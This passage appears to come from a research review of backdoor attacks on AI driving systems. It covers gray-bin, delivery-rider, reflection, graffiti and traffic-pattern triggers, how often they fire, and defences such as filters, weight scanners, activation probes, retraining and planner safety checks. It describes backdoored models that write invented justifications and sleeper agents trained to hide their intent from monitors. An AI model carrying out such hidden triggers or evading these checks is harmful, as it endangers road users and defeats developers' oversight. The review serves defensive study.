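| Yellow rider, in some test clips only part of the time | 64.8% |
| Yellow bicycle | 31.4% |
| Rider in blue | 24.6% |
| Yellow rider in all four frames, model without a backdoor | 12.5% |

The two objects similar to the trigger set off the dangerous behaviour about 2 to 2.5 times as often as the yellow rider did in the model without a backdoor. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depends on the specific rider, which is true of its strongest effect. But a car that ignored a quarter of riders in blue would be dangerous even without an attacker, and its developer would have a good chance of noticing.

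The researchers added the rider to nuScenes recordings, partly by hand and partly with an image-editing model, although they call the trigger physical. The planned path did not affect the rest of the video, so no collision could occur.

A text description would very probably mention an oncoming rider, because the rider is a hazard, but it might not mention the yellow helmet. "A cyclist is approaching" fits both the yellow rider and the blue one, so a decision model that reads only this sentence cannot tell them apart.

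### Traffic as a trigger

A trigger can also be something other road users do. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by two other cars, such as both passing the backdoored car at the same moment. The backdoored car then turns sharply left or brakes suddenly.

These driving agents learned from recorded drives with a score for good and bad behaviour, and the attacker had altered 10% of the recordings. The test was closed-loop, meaning the agents' decisions moved the car in the MetaDrive simulator. The main measure was the share of 100 runs in which the car failed to reach its destination.

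When the trigger was two cars passing at once and the attacker's chosen action was a left turn, the best driving agent failed in every run on easy, medium and hard roads. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while the other overtook, caused failure in 90% of runs on easy roads and 56% on hard ones. Without a trigger, the backdoored agents failed in 0% to 34% of runs, compared with 0% to 23% for an agent without a backdoor.

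The attack worked better on some kinds of agent than on others. An agent that simply imitated the recorded driving failed in 31% of runs on hard roads when the trigger appeared and in 35% when it did not, so the backdoor did not raise its failure rate on those roads.

The near-miss results resemble those for the gray bin. When the training data contained no counterexamples, manoeuvres similar to the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two, made the agent fail in 78% to 100% of runs. After Chen and colleagues added such manoeuvres to the training data, paired with normal responses, the rate fell to between 0% and 13%.

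No real vehicle took part, but the other cars moved along the simulated road, so the trigger was more than an edit to a picture. Instead of images, the agents received numbers taken directly from the simulator, which gave the car's own speed and heading and lidar-style measurements of its surroundings.

This makes the study more relevant to text-based driving than most image studies. DiLu's descriptor records the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby vehicles, and colour and lighting do not affect those numbers. Two cars passing at the same time would therefore appear in the text. But a single description covers only one moment, so a trigger that unfolds over several seconds might be recognisable only if the prompt also included earlier descriptions.

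A free-text descriptor would be less dependable because vision-language models are poor at judging motion from images. Ordinary drivers could also produce the trigger by accident, perhaps more easily than someone could happen to leave a bin that matches the trigger in the road.

### Reflections and graffiti

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* used faint reflections, like those a windscreen might show, as triggers. The attacker wanted to delay the decision. When a reflection appeared, the backdoored model wrote a long irrelevant passage before its answer, which could still be correct.

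The researchers used only reflections overlaid digitally on driving images. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 46% across two models, six reflected objects and two kinds of irrelevant text. With 20% poisoned, it ranged from 61% to 71% for the two objects tested. At three of the four poisoning levels, though, the study lists results for both kinds of text that are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

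In the example the study highlights, the average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. At 20 words per second, the extra words would take 2.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres. But even the normal answer would take almost nine seconds, so no car could use such a model for urgent decisions. Testing a system that gives short answers would give a better idea of the danger.

Reflections that the model had not been trained on also set off the backdoor. A model trained to respond to a bicycle's reflection often responded to a motorbike's. One trained on reflections in the front camera responded in 43.1% of cases with that camera and 37.3% with the rear camera. This helps an attacker who cannot control exactly what the windscreen reflects. It also makes accidental activation more likely, because reflections are common on the road.

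An untampered descriptor would probably not describe a faint reflection, so the reflection could not set off a backdoor in the decision model. At worst, the descriptor might describe the reflection as a real object. A reflection backdoor in the descriptor would be more serious, because it could make the description so long that it arrives too late for the decision model to use.

Graffiti is visible but would arouse little suspicion on a city wall. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined graffiti with a driving question asked in Chinese instead of English. An image-editing model added the graffiti to DriveLM images, so this trigger was never physical either. Averaged over three poisoning levels, the combination succeeded in 86.7% of cases with the smaller of two models and 90.0% with the larger.

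The two halves of the trigger contributed very unequally.

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Change of language only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The change of language accounted for almost all of the effect, and with the larger model the combination succeeded slightly less often than the language change alone. The success rates at each poisoning level are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test cases per level. The difference between 85.0% and 86.7% would then be a single case out of 60.

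Wang and colleagues argue that the graffiti makes the backdoor more selective, and report false activations in 0.19% of clean cases with the smaller model and none with the larger. But clean cases contain neither half of the trigger, so these rates do not cover the more relevant case of a Chinese question on a street without graffiti. If the question alone were enough to set off the backdoor, any passenger who spoke Chinese to the car might activate it.

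*FlowHijack* reports that robot models respond more to what they see than to subtle changes in wording. This finding and the graffiti results can both be correct, because a switch from English to Chinese is not a subtle change and the robot models are a different kind of system.

A free-text descriptor might mention graffiti, though a developer who wants short descriptions would have little reason to include it. Graffiti also would not normally change the language the descriptor writes in. Someone would have to change the language of the prompt, so this attack is more like the trigger words in the bin study than a roadside object.

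### What text removes and what it adds

In most of these studies, the first difficulty was keeping the backdoor from activating everywhere. Models trained on poisoned examples alone, or with too little contrast, learned to respond to almost any street, obstacle or passing car. Adding counterexamples made the response narrower but usually lowered the attack success rate somewhat. A high success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how the model responds to similar objects. The near-100% rates in the image study, for example, came from models that gave the dangerous answer almost everywhere.

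This part of the evidence carries over to text-based systems because it concerns what the model learns from its examples. The difficulties with distance, angle and hidden objects affect only the descriptor. Once the words "gray trash bin" are in the prompt, the decision model is unaffected by whether the bin was five metres away or 40. Zhan and colleagues accordingly class the gray bin as a fixed text trigger, unlike their own knife and vase.

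Text descriptions of the same object can vary in wording, which the bin study hardly tested. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned backdoor did not respond to similar but incorrect trigger phrases, which suggests that a backdoor can depend closely on exact wording. A backdoor trained on whole scenes might respond to meaning instead, much as the reflection backdoor responded to motorbikes as it did to bicycles.

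Missing details limit the attacker in another way. Suppose a descriptor gives an object's colour in only 40% of descriptions. In the other 60%, a gray bin and a blue bin produce the same text, so the decision model must treat them alike. If *a* and *b* are the acceleration rates for gray and blue bins when the text gives the colour, and *c* is the rate when it does not, then:

attack success − false activation = (0.4*a* + 0.6*c*) − (0.4*b* + 0.6*c*) = 0.4(*a* − *b*)

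The difference cannot exceed 40 percentage points, however well the attacker trains the model. With GPT-3.5, the difference for the gray-bin backdoor was 66 points when the text always gave the colour, and it would shrink to about 26 with this descriptor. The attacker could still decide what the car does when the colour is missing, but the car would then either ignore most gray bins or accelerate towards most blue ones.

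## Whether anyone would notice the backdoor

A car that accelerated towards most blue bins would soon attract attention. Researchers call a backdoor stealthy if it avoids attention, but they may mean any of four things: the trigger object looks ordinary on a street, the description reads naturally, the model performs well when the trigger is absent, or the model's written reasoning raises no suspicion. A backdoor that is stealthy in one sense may not be in another. For example, a filter for odd words did not detect the gray-bin backdoor, but the model's written reasoning revealed it.

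### An ordinary object in an unusual place

Few people would report a trash bin at the kerb, but the attack is dangerous mainly when the bin stands in the car's lane, where it looks less ordinary. Other drivers would brake for it, and someone might drag it away. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether passers-by would find the bin suspicious.

A pedestrian with a red balloon, one of the triggers in the 2024 image study, looks normal almost anywhere. But an object common enough to go unnoticed will also appear when no attacker is present, and each of those encounters could reveal the backdoor.

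### Descriptions without odd words

One defence against trigger words is a filter called ONION, which scores how out of place each word in a text looks and deletes the words with the highest scores. Jiao and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 with backdoors for trigger words and for the gray-bin scene.

| Words deleted per prompt | Attack success, trigger words | Attack success, trigger scene | Clean accuracy, trigger-word model | Clean accuracy, trigger-scene model |
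|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| 10 | 24% | 76% | 64% | 60% |

A filter that deleted ten words stopped most of the trigger-word attacks but hardly affected the trigger scene, where the change from 78% to 76% is a single test case. The words "gray trash bin" fit naturally into a description of a street, so little marks them for deletion. Deleting them would disarm the backdoor, but it would also be dangerous because it would hide an obstacle from the decision model. Even when used against trigger words, the filter led to five more wrong decisions in 50 ordinary scenes and made processing about eight times slower.

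The same weakness affects other triggers defined by meaning rather than by particular words. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) lists them as a case where input filtering fails, and *Propaganda AI* (2025) notes that defences built for unusual words or sentence structures do not directly address them.

A poisoned entry in the retrieval database is easier to find, because it contains a rare phrase that a filter or an attentive reader might notice. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether clean examples in the same prompt could outweigh one poisoned entry. With two clean examples, PaLM2 mostly decided sensibly again, but GPT-3.5 still followed the attacker almost every time with ten, so filling the database with clean examples is not a dependable defence.

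### Performance on ordinary scenes

Developers test a model before they use it, so they may notice a backdoor that makes it drive worse. On HighwayEnv, the scene-trigger backdoor cut GPT-3.5's clean accuracy from 100% to 78%. A developer can work out every correct answer in that task without a second model for comparison. At 78% accuracy, a test of ten scenes would show at least one mistake 92% of the time.

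The street scenes are less revealing, because GPT-3.5's loss of eight percentage points there is within chance for a test of 50 scenes. A developer would need about 530 scenes for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison also requires a model fine-tuned without a backdoor, which someone who downloads a finished model probably does not have. Even a confirmed loss could have an innocent explanation, such as poor training data.

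Other studies found smaller losses or none. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, the clean model scored 79.83 on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and the ten backdoored versions scored between 79.55 and 79.68. On a second set, GQA, no version lost more than 0.41 points. These tests cover general image understanding, so they do not measure whether the backdoored models drove as well as the clean one.

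*BackdoorVLM* reports drops of about 1.5 points on VQAv2, from 76.7 to 75.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.1 to 81.7 for Qwen2.5-VL. But it compares the backdoored models with the originals before any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself could account for the drops. In the graffiti study by Wang and colleagues, the backdoored driving model improved on BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A developer who looked only for falling scores would have found nothing wrong, though better word overlap does not necessarily mean safer driving.

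A backdoor can damage a model's ordinary performance enough to be noticed. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026; not the Huang and colleagues who surveyed attacks on robots), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in language-model agents that use software tools. In six configurations the backdoor worked every time, but the agent completed only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 50% to 69% for the untouched model. A basic acceptance test would have caught these six.

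Clean accuracy also doesn't reflect false activations when the test set contains no objects that resemble the trigger. A developer who used only recorded drives might never see the model accelerate towards an obstacle.

### What the model writes before it accelerates

The gray-bin backdoor is easiest to notice in the model's written reasoning. In an example from Jiao and colleagues, the description mentions a gray trash bin directly in the car's path. The model cites a nonexistent special law about gray bins in front of the car, writes that the scene satisfies it, and concludes that it must begin a special kind of reasoning. It then suggests that the situation could be a speed-management training exercise and decides to accelerate. Anyone who read this log would suspect tampering, and a text search for the law would find every other decision that cited it.

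The household robot left a similar trace. Before putting the knife on the bed, it wrote that entering the kitchen required it to follow an extra plan with a strange name.

These traces appear when the trigger does, so a developer who never tests a gray bin may not see them. The near-miss training examples had their own reasoning pattern, so the model's comments on a blue bin might also look odd and give the developer an earlier sign.

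It is doubtful that other backdoors would be detectable in this way. However, the gray-bin backdoor was both reliable and selective only when its training included the reasoning that exposed it, which suggests that an attacker might have to leave a visible trace.

But the image study achieved low false activation rates with answers that fitted each picture and announced no rule. It measured those rates on pictures with no substitute object, however. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* also summarises earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. That research found that training can shape a model's written reasoning to hide its intent. Huang and colleagues trained their agents to write a fixed phrase on recognising a trigger, but only so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action.

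An invented traffic law in a model's logged reasoning is strong evidence of a backdoor, but sensible-looking reasoning does little to rule one out. Systems that skip written reasoning to save time would leave no such evidence.

A developer could also check the log without trusting the model's reasoning, by using a program to flag every case in which the description puts an obstacle in the lane and the model decides to accelerate. The program would catch the gray-bin decision whatever justification the model gave. Some automatic check is necessary because a system that decides once per second produces 3,600 log entries an hour. The program would miss cases in which the descriptor left out the object, and it cannot detect a backdoor in the descriptor itself.

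### What daily driving would reveal

False activations could expose a backdoor once cars are in use. Suppose a car meets ten near-miss scenes a day and the backdoor fires in 12% of them, the rate for GPT-3.5 on the street scenes. The car would then make an average of 1.2 dangerous decisions a day. The ten scenes a day are invented, and the 12% comes from only 50 scenes, so the table also shows both ends of its confidence interval and a much lower rate.

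| False activation rate | Dangerous decisions per car per day | Chance of at least one per car per day | Dangerous decisions per day, 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2.4 | 94% | 2,400 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 72% | 1,200 |
| 6% | 0.6 | 46% | 600 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the descriptor reports every near-miss object. If it reported only a third of them, the 12% rate would still give 0.4 dangerous decisions per car per day, or 400 a day across 1,000 cars. A manufacturer that recorded the decisions could not overlook that many for long.

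Noticing the problem is easier than recognising it as a backdoor. Suppose each car also meets a real trigger, a gray bin in its lane, once every 100 days and accelerates 78% of the time. That adds 0.0078 dangerous decisions a day to the 1.2 from near-miss objects, so more than 99% of the incidents would not involve a gray bin. Engineers would see a car that sometimes accelerates towards blue bins, mailboxes and footballs, and might reasonably conclude that it handles obstacles badly. They would probably still withdraw or retrain the model, which would protect the public even if nobody discovered the attack.

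A developer is much less likely to notice the backdoor with only a few test cars. At a false activation rate of 0.1%, twenty cars would make one dangerous decision every five days, and the developer could easily mistake it for an ordinary error. This is a particular risk with research prototypes, where a few extra mistakes would not stand out. Even the GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned without the backdoor disagreed with the reference answer in 28% of street scenes. A safety driver who brakes in time may also hide the pattern if the developer counts the intervention without checking what the model had decided.

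Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger, which helps defenders. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often worked, and in some models a single fragment was enough. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied models that gave harmful answers only after a certain instruction, in one case an instruction about ducks. Rewording the instruction did not stop the behaviour, but the strength of the effect depended on how close the new wording was in meaning. One variation produced harmful answers in 23.8% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the original.

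Souly and colleagues had found the opposite with their fine-tuned backdoor, which did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Developers therefore cannot count on such phrases to reveal every backdoor.

A long record without incidents doesn't show that a driving system has no backdoor. If a fleet passes 3,000 objects that resemble the trigger and never accelerates, the developer can be about 95% confident that the false activation rate on such objects is below 0.1%. But if none of the cars has encountered the trigger itself, the record contains no evidence about how they would respond to it.

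### Training the backdoor away

A developer who suspects a model has a backdoor but does not know the trigger can train it further on clean examples. Jiao and colleagues tried this on HighwayEnv with a trigger-word backdoor, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 58%. Clean accuracy stayed at 100%, so the remaining successes were due to the backdoor and not to ordinary driving errors.

Training on examples that paired the trigger phrase with correct answers removed the backdoor completely, but this is useful only after someone has found the phrase. A third defence, which randomly varied the wording of the training data, had no effect.

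The researchers did not test any of these defences on scene triggers, and it is hard to guess how well they would work. The gray-bin backdoor might be easier to remove, because it was less reliable to begin with and because training on clean driving data teaches a model to slow down for obstacles. But the clean data may not include a gray bin in a lane, in which case nothing in it would directly contradict the backdoor.

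The image study had more success removing a backdoor that used a physical trigger. The researchers took a LLaVA-1.5 model with a backdoor triggered by a football and trained it on 600 to 3,000 clean pictures from the rear cameras of nuScenes cars. The attack success rate generally fell as they added pictures and was close to zero with 3,000.

The paper argues that this defence is infeasible for companies that rely on other firms' models, because it takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model. That seems too pessimistic. Three thousand pictures is not many for a carmaker, which may do at least that much training to adapt a model to its own cameras. A better reason for caution is that the experiment tested only one trigger object and one model.

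Clean training does not always work so well. According to Microsoft, research by the AI company Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. The different results could be because the clean pictures in the football experiment required the same kind of driving decision as the poisoned ones, whereas general safety training may barely cover the task in which a backdoor is hidden. No experiment here tests this explanation.

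Huang and colleagues tested a defense in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor in the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting the known backdoor was enough to erase the unknown one. In the rest, the unknown backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the action the defender had planted.

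The second step, training the model to ignore the defender's backdoor, removed most of the backdoors that remained after the first. The unknown backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second still removed 19 of 21.

In these experiments, the original backdoor never survived intact when both backdoors had the same type of trigger, such as two place names. But triggers of the same type also shared the phrase that the agent wrote on recognising them, and a real attacker would not use the defender's phrase. A carmaker therefore might not be able to remove an unknown object trigger by planting another object trigger and training it away.

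These triggers were place names, a range of network addresses, the language of a request, and its formality. Language and formality are properties of a whole message, so they resemble a scene somewhat more than a secret phrase does. None of the triggers requires the model to combine an object with its colour and position, and all the experiments used one model with eight billion parameters.

Some cleaned models stopped taking the harmful action but kept traces of the trigger in their internal layers. The researchers could measure this because they knew the original trigger. A carmaker that does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the cleaning has worked.

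### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Scanning methods look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for suspicious strings. It ranks these strings by how strongly they capture the model's attention and how predictable they make its output.

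*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about once in 18 tries.

Microsoft's scanner is only partly suited to the gray-bin backdoor. Microsoft says it works best on fixed responses, and this backdoor always produces the same decision but with varying reasoning before it. A model might reproduce the words "gray trash bin", since the trigger examples repeat them, but they would look harmless in a list of fragments from a driving dataset.

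Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model whose trigger was defined by meaning.

Much of the other research on scanning for backdoors also concerns trigger phrases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, describes tests on language models with backdoors triggered by random sentences of 5 to 20 words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a method that examines a model's weights without running the model. The method's top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but for none of 16 models built to evade the method.

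In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied hidden behaviours that included a backdoor triggered by the topic of a prompt. They compared each suspect model with the public model it came from and turned the differences into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the best method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten. No method withstood every attempt at evasion.

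Such a list would be harder to interpret for a driving model. The word "whale" is a clear warning if a model secretly talks about whales, but the list for a model that secretly accelerates might contain "accelerate", which any model fine-tuned for driving has learned to write. Lists of possible trigger words have the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high for those models, so "bin" on such a list might mean only that the training data included bins.

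Haselhorst and colleagues' method comes closest to what detecting a scene trigger requires. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not include the trigger, the imitation does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects, and look for groups where the two disagree.

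One of their backdoors responded only to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The disagreement was unusually large for prompts about Harry Potter in general and about obsession with other fictional worlds, so an auditor could have got close to the trigger without guessing it. In a driving model, scenes with blue bins might similarly produce unusually large disagreement and lead the auditor to the gray bin that triggers the backdoor.

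For all eight backdoored models in the study, prompts containing the actual trigger fell far outside the normal range. One trigger was a combination, like a gray bin, and required the user both to claim a link to the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. Prompts that met both conditions differed less from ordinary prompts than prompts with the other seven triggers did, but they still stood out clearly. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, it failed to fire in more than half of the cases where it should have.

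The results have limits that matter for cars. The researchers deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups close to the triggers, and a carmaker would need a similarly broad collection of scene descriptions, including objects that are rare on roads. All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters and read only text. The method produces a ranking for a person to investigate, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

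A probe could also monitor the model while it drives. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on sleeper agents in which probes ranked a harmful case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when they were built from examples without the trigger. Those were controlled text experiments, and it is unclear whether a probe would react to a gray bin in a street description.

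All these scans and probes need access to the model's weights or internal activity. A carmaker could use them on a downloaded LLaMA2, but only OpenAI could use them on a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. A customer without that access can still compare different models' answers. *Propaganda AI* proposes asking several models about the same concepts and flagging cases where one gives unusually uniform answers that differ from the others'. For driving, a developer could give several decision models the same scenes and examine those in which only one consistently accelerates. Such a result would justify investigation but wouldn't prove there is a backdoor, and the comparison can find the gray bin trigger only if the scenes include the bin.

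Vision-language models that describe the scene have even less protection. Microsoft had not tested its scanner on models that process images, and *BackdoorVLM* states that its benchmark does not yet support backdoor detection or removal.

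## Whether the rest of the vehicle would stop the wrong decision

Suppose nobody notices the backdoor and the model decides to accelerate towards a bin. That decision is only text until the rest of the vehicle acts on it. The planner might reject the decision if it finds no safe path that fits it. Fixed rules might limit the car's speed or require a minimum distance to the object ahead. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function in many ordinary cars, might brake when its sensors detect an imminent collision, or a human driver might take over.

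The earlier calculation of the whole chain used an invented figure of 50% for the chance that nothing would override the decision. The true chance depends largely on whether the safeguards use the same information as the decision model.

### Shared and independent measurements

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, reviewed earlier driving systems built on language models. Developers typically left the model's actions unchecked, or checked them with fixed rules, another language model, or software that measures how critical a situation is. The table compares some of these checks with an emergency brake and a human driver.

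| Safeguard | Usual source of information | Errors it shares with the decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | The same written description | Everything wrong in the description |
| Planner check or fixed rule | The list of detected objects, which a template descriptor also uses | Missing or misplaced objects |
| Automatic emergency braking | Its own radar or camera | Few, if its sensors and software are really separate |
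| Human driver | A direct view of the road | None |

A planner that checks paths against the same object list the text descriptor uses may still be able to stop a wrong decision caused by the gray-bin backdoor. The backdoor normally activates only when the text mentions the bin. If a template descriptor writes that text from the list of detected objects, the bin must be on the list, so the planner has its position. If the detector missed the bin, the planner's check would miss it too, but the decision model would not receive the trigger.

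This protection disappears if the descriptor is a vision-language model. It might write "gray trash bin" when the separate object detector has no class for bins, so the decision model would receive the trigger while the planner treated the lane as empty. A backdoor in the detector would be worse, because a pedestrian the detector missed would be absent from both the description and the planner's check.

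*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) gives an example of a check with its own sensor, on a robot rather than a car. The check used only the robot's lidar and could override the main controller. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the check on, and a collision rate of 27.8% (five in 18) with it off. It completed its task in 61.1% of runs either way. In one failure, a tracking system misjudged the robot's position, but the robot still avoided the obstacles. Eighteen runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate of 15% with the check on, but they show the advantage of a separate sensor.

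A car's automatic emergency brake could serve the same purpose, provided it stays enabled while the automated system is driving. It might still not react to a bin, because developers design these brakes mainly for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and try to avoid braking for harmless objects.

### A planner that can reject the choice

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, put a safety check after a language model in the motorway simulator HighwayEnv. (They are not the Wang and colleagues of the graffiti study.) A template describes the surrounding vehicles, and GPT-4 chooses the left, middle or right lane. A planner then searches for steering and acceleration commands that take the car as far forward as possible without abrupt changes.

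The commands must keep the car on the road and in the chosen lane, and they must be physically possible. They must also leave a minimum distance *L* to every vehicle in that lane. Because forecasts are uncertain, the planner treats each vehicle's future position as an interval from *x*₁ to *x*₂ and keeps the car's own position *x* away from both ends:

|*x* − *x*₁| ≥ *L* and |*x* − *x*₂| ≥ *L*

If no commands meet these conditions, the planner reports the failure to GPT-4, which chooses again. If no lane works, the car stays where it is and brakes with a deceleration of

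*a* = (*v*² − *u*²) / (2(*d* − *ε*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *d* the smallest gap that the forecast allows, and *ε* a safety margin.

A check has to act early, as the formula shows for a stationary bin. To stop with a five-metre margin, a car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) must brake at a gentle 2.8 m/s² if it starts 40 metres from the bin. If it first accelerates to 17 m/s and starts braking only 20 metres from the bin, it must brake at 9.6 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

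In five test runs with more than 300 decisions by GPT-4, the car never collided. The earlier system by Fu and colleagues, which used a simple safety rule that ignored the car's dynamics, crashed in four of its five runs. In a second experiment on lane changes, Wang and colleagues report no collisions in 17 runs. They report collision rates of 47.1% for Fu and colleagues' system and 23.1% for their own system without emergency braking. The 23.1% matches three collisions in 13 runs but no whole number of collisions in 17, so the systems probably had different numbers of runs.

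The design also limits a backdoor because GPT-4 chooses only the lane. The planner sets the speed, so a tampered model could not order the car to accelerate. The main weakness is the assumption that the intervals always contain the other vehicles' true positions, which fails if the detector misses a vehicle.

Three of the researchers, including Jiao, later worked on the gray-bin study. Its driving tests did not include this planner.

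### Checking each action before the car takes it

The check in *SanDRA* is stricter. A template describes the scene, and the language model returns three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" with "follow lane", ranked from best to worst. The software translates each pair into a logical formula *φ*. Accelerating, for example, means keeping the acceleration above 0.2 m/s² throughout the period checked.

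The software then computes the reachable set *R*ₖ(*φ*), which contains every state the car could be in after *k* time steps if it follows *φ* and touches no obstacle. The action passes if

*R*ₖ(*φ*) ≠ ∅ for every *k* from 0 to *h*

At every step up to the horizon *h*, there must be somewhere the car could safely be. The car takes the first pair that passes. If none passes, it follows an emergency plan that the software has computed in parallel, such as braking to a standstill.

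In one example, a car whose user had asked it to drive faster approached a junction behind another vehicle. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The reachable set shrank until it was empty at step 24 of 25, because the vehicle ahead blocked every remaining position. The software rejected that choice and the second one, then accepted the third, which was to slow down and stay in lane.

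Lin and colleagues compared the system with DiLu in HighwayEnv under three traffic conditions. They predicted other vehicles' movements in two ways, by assuming that each vehicle would keep its speed and by allowing for everything it could do within assumed physical and legal limits. The ranges below cover the three conditions.

| System | Runs without a collision | Share of steps with an emergency action | Average distance in completed runs |
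|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3–93.3% | – | 94.8–116.5 m |
| SanDRA, constant speed | 73.3–83.3% | 6.5–7.3% | 93.7–114.4 m |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86.4–113.6 m |
| The same, plus traffic rules | 100% | 25.8–26.9% | 70.1–85.6 m |

Only the cautious predictions or, in most conditions, traffic rules prevented every collision. Each result comes from 30 runs, but these cover only ten traffic situations, each repeated three times.

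None of the language models had a backdoor. This matters less here than in most tests because the check does not depend on why the model chose an action, so it would reject a malicious acceleration for the same reason as a mistaken one. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer.

If a gray bin is in the lane, the car would probably brake hard rather than crash. The horizon in these tests was 1.6 seconds with the cautious predictions. A car at 14 metres per second covers about 22 metres in that time, so the check could allow it to accelerate towards a bin 50 metres away. The emergency plan would then have to stop the car as it got closer. This assumes that the bin is on the obstacle list, which supplies both the description and the check.

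### Wrong decisions that pass

A check for collisions can easily miss needless braking. A car that stops when the road ahead is clear hits nothing in front of it, but the driver behind may not stop in time. Wang and colleagues leave the vehicle behind out of their emergency braking design, reasoning that their car usually drives faster than the others.

*SanDRA* includes a German traffic rule against braking abruptly without a reason, but its software treats any emergency action as a sufficient reason. A tampered model could therefore make the safeguard stop the car by proposing only dangerous actions. The extra stops might not stand out, because the version with traffic rules already took an emergency action in about a quarter of all steps. Lin and colleagues attribute many of these emergency actions to test scenes that began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

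A legal but badly timed lane change is also hard to catch. In the gray-bin study's motorway test, moving into the wrong lane could still leave 4.8 seconds to a collision, so a check covering only the next 1.6 seconds would probably accept the move. The attack would succeed by the study's measure, but the car could still slow down and avoid a crash. The lane change might force another driver to brake, and a check that only tests whether a collision is avoidable would allow that.

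Speeding past a bin at the kerb is similar. The lane is clear, so only a speed limit would stop the car from accelerating, and only once it reached that limit.

Developers can make a check stricter, but a car that refuses too many actions may not finish its route in time. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system with an adjustable verifier, tested on 34 simulated routes. Raising the verifier's threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 reduced collisions from two to one but increased the number of routes on which the car ran out of time from two to eight. A difference of one collision is too small to establish a benefit, while the increase in unfinished routes is clearer.

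### When the forecast is wrong

Some systems use a forecast to improve the decision itself. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), the decision model receives the predicted consequences of each possible action, which reduced its collision rate in a simulated motorway merge from 26.0% to 2.4%. A model with a backdoor could still choose the dangerous action despite these predictions, because nothing checks its answer afterwards.

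In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several actions, a learned world model predicts what would follow from each, and a scoring program picks the safest. This check is only as reliable as the world model's predictions. The car collided in only two of 1,000 simulated drives (0.20%), but it reached its destination in just 51.10%.

*BadDreamer*, the 2026 study with the yellow delivery rider, shows how a world model could fail. Shuai and colleagues altered only the world model's training videos. The rider appeared in the four frames the model received but not in the four it had to predict, which were left as originally recorded. The model therefore learned to predict that this rider would disappear. They trained the action module, which plans the car's path from the world model's internal forecast, only on correct driving data.

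With 5% of the training clips altered, the rider disappeared from the forecast in 92.5% of triggered clips, and in 90.3% the planned path continued forward when the vehicle should have yielded. When the rider was missing from the forecast, the action module nearly always planned as if the road were clear. Even with a world model that had no backdoor, the rider disappeared in 18.8% of clips, so the pipeline was not very reliable without an attack.

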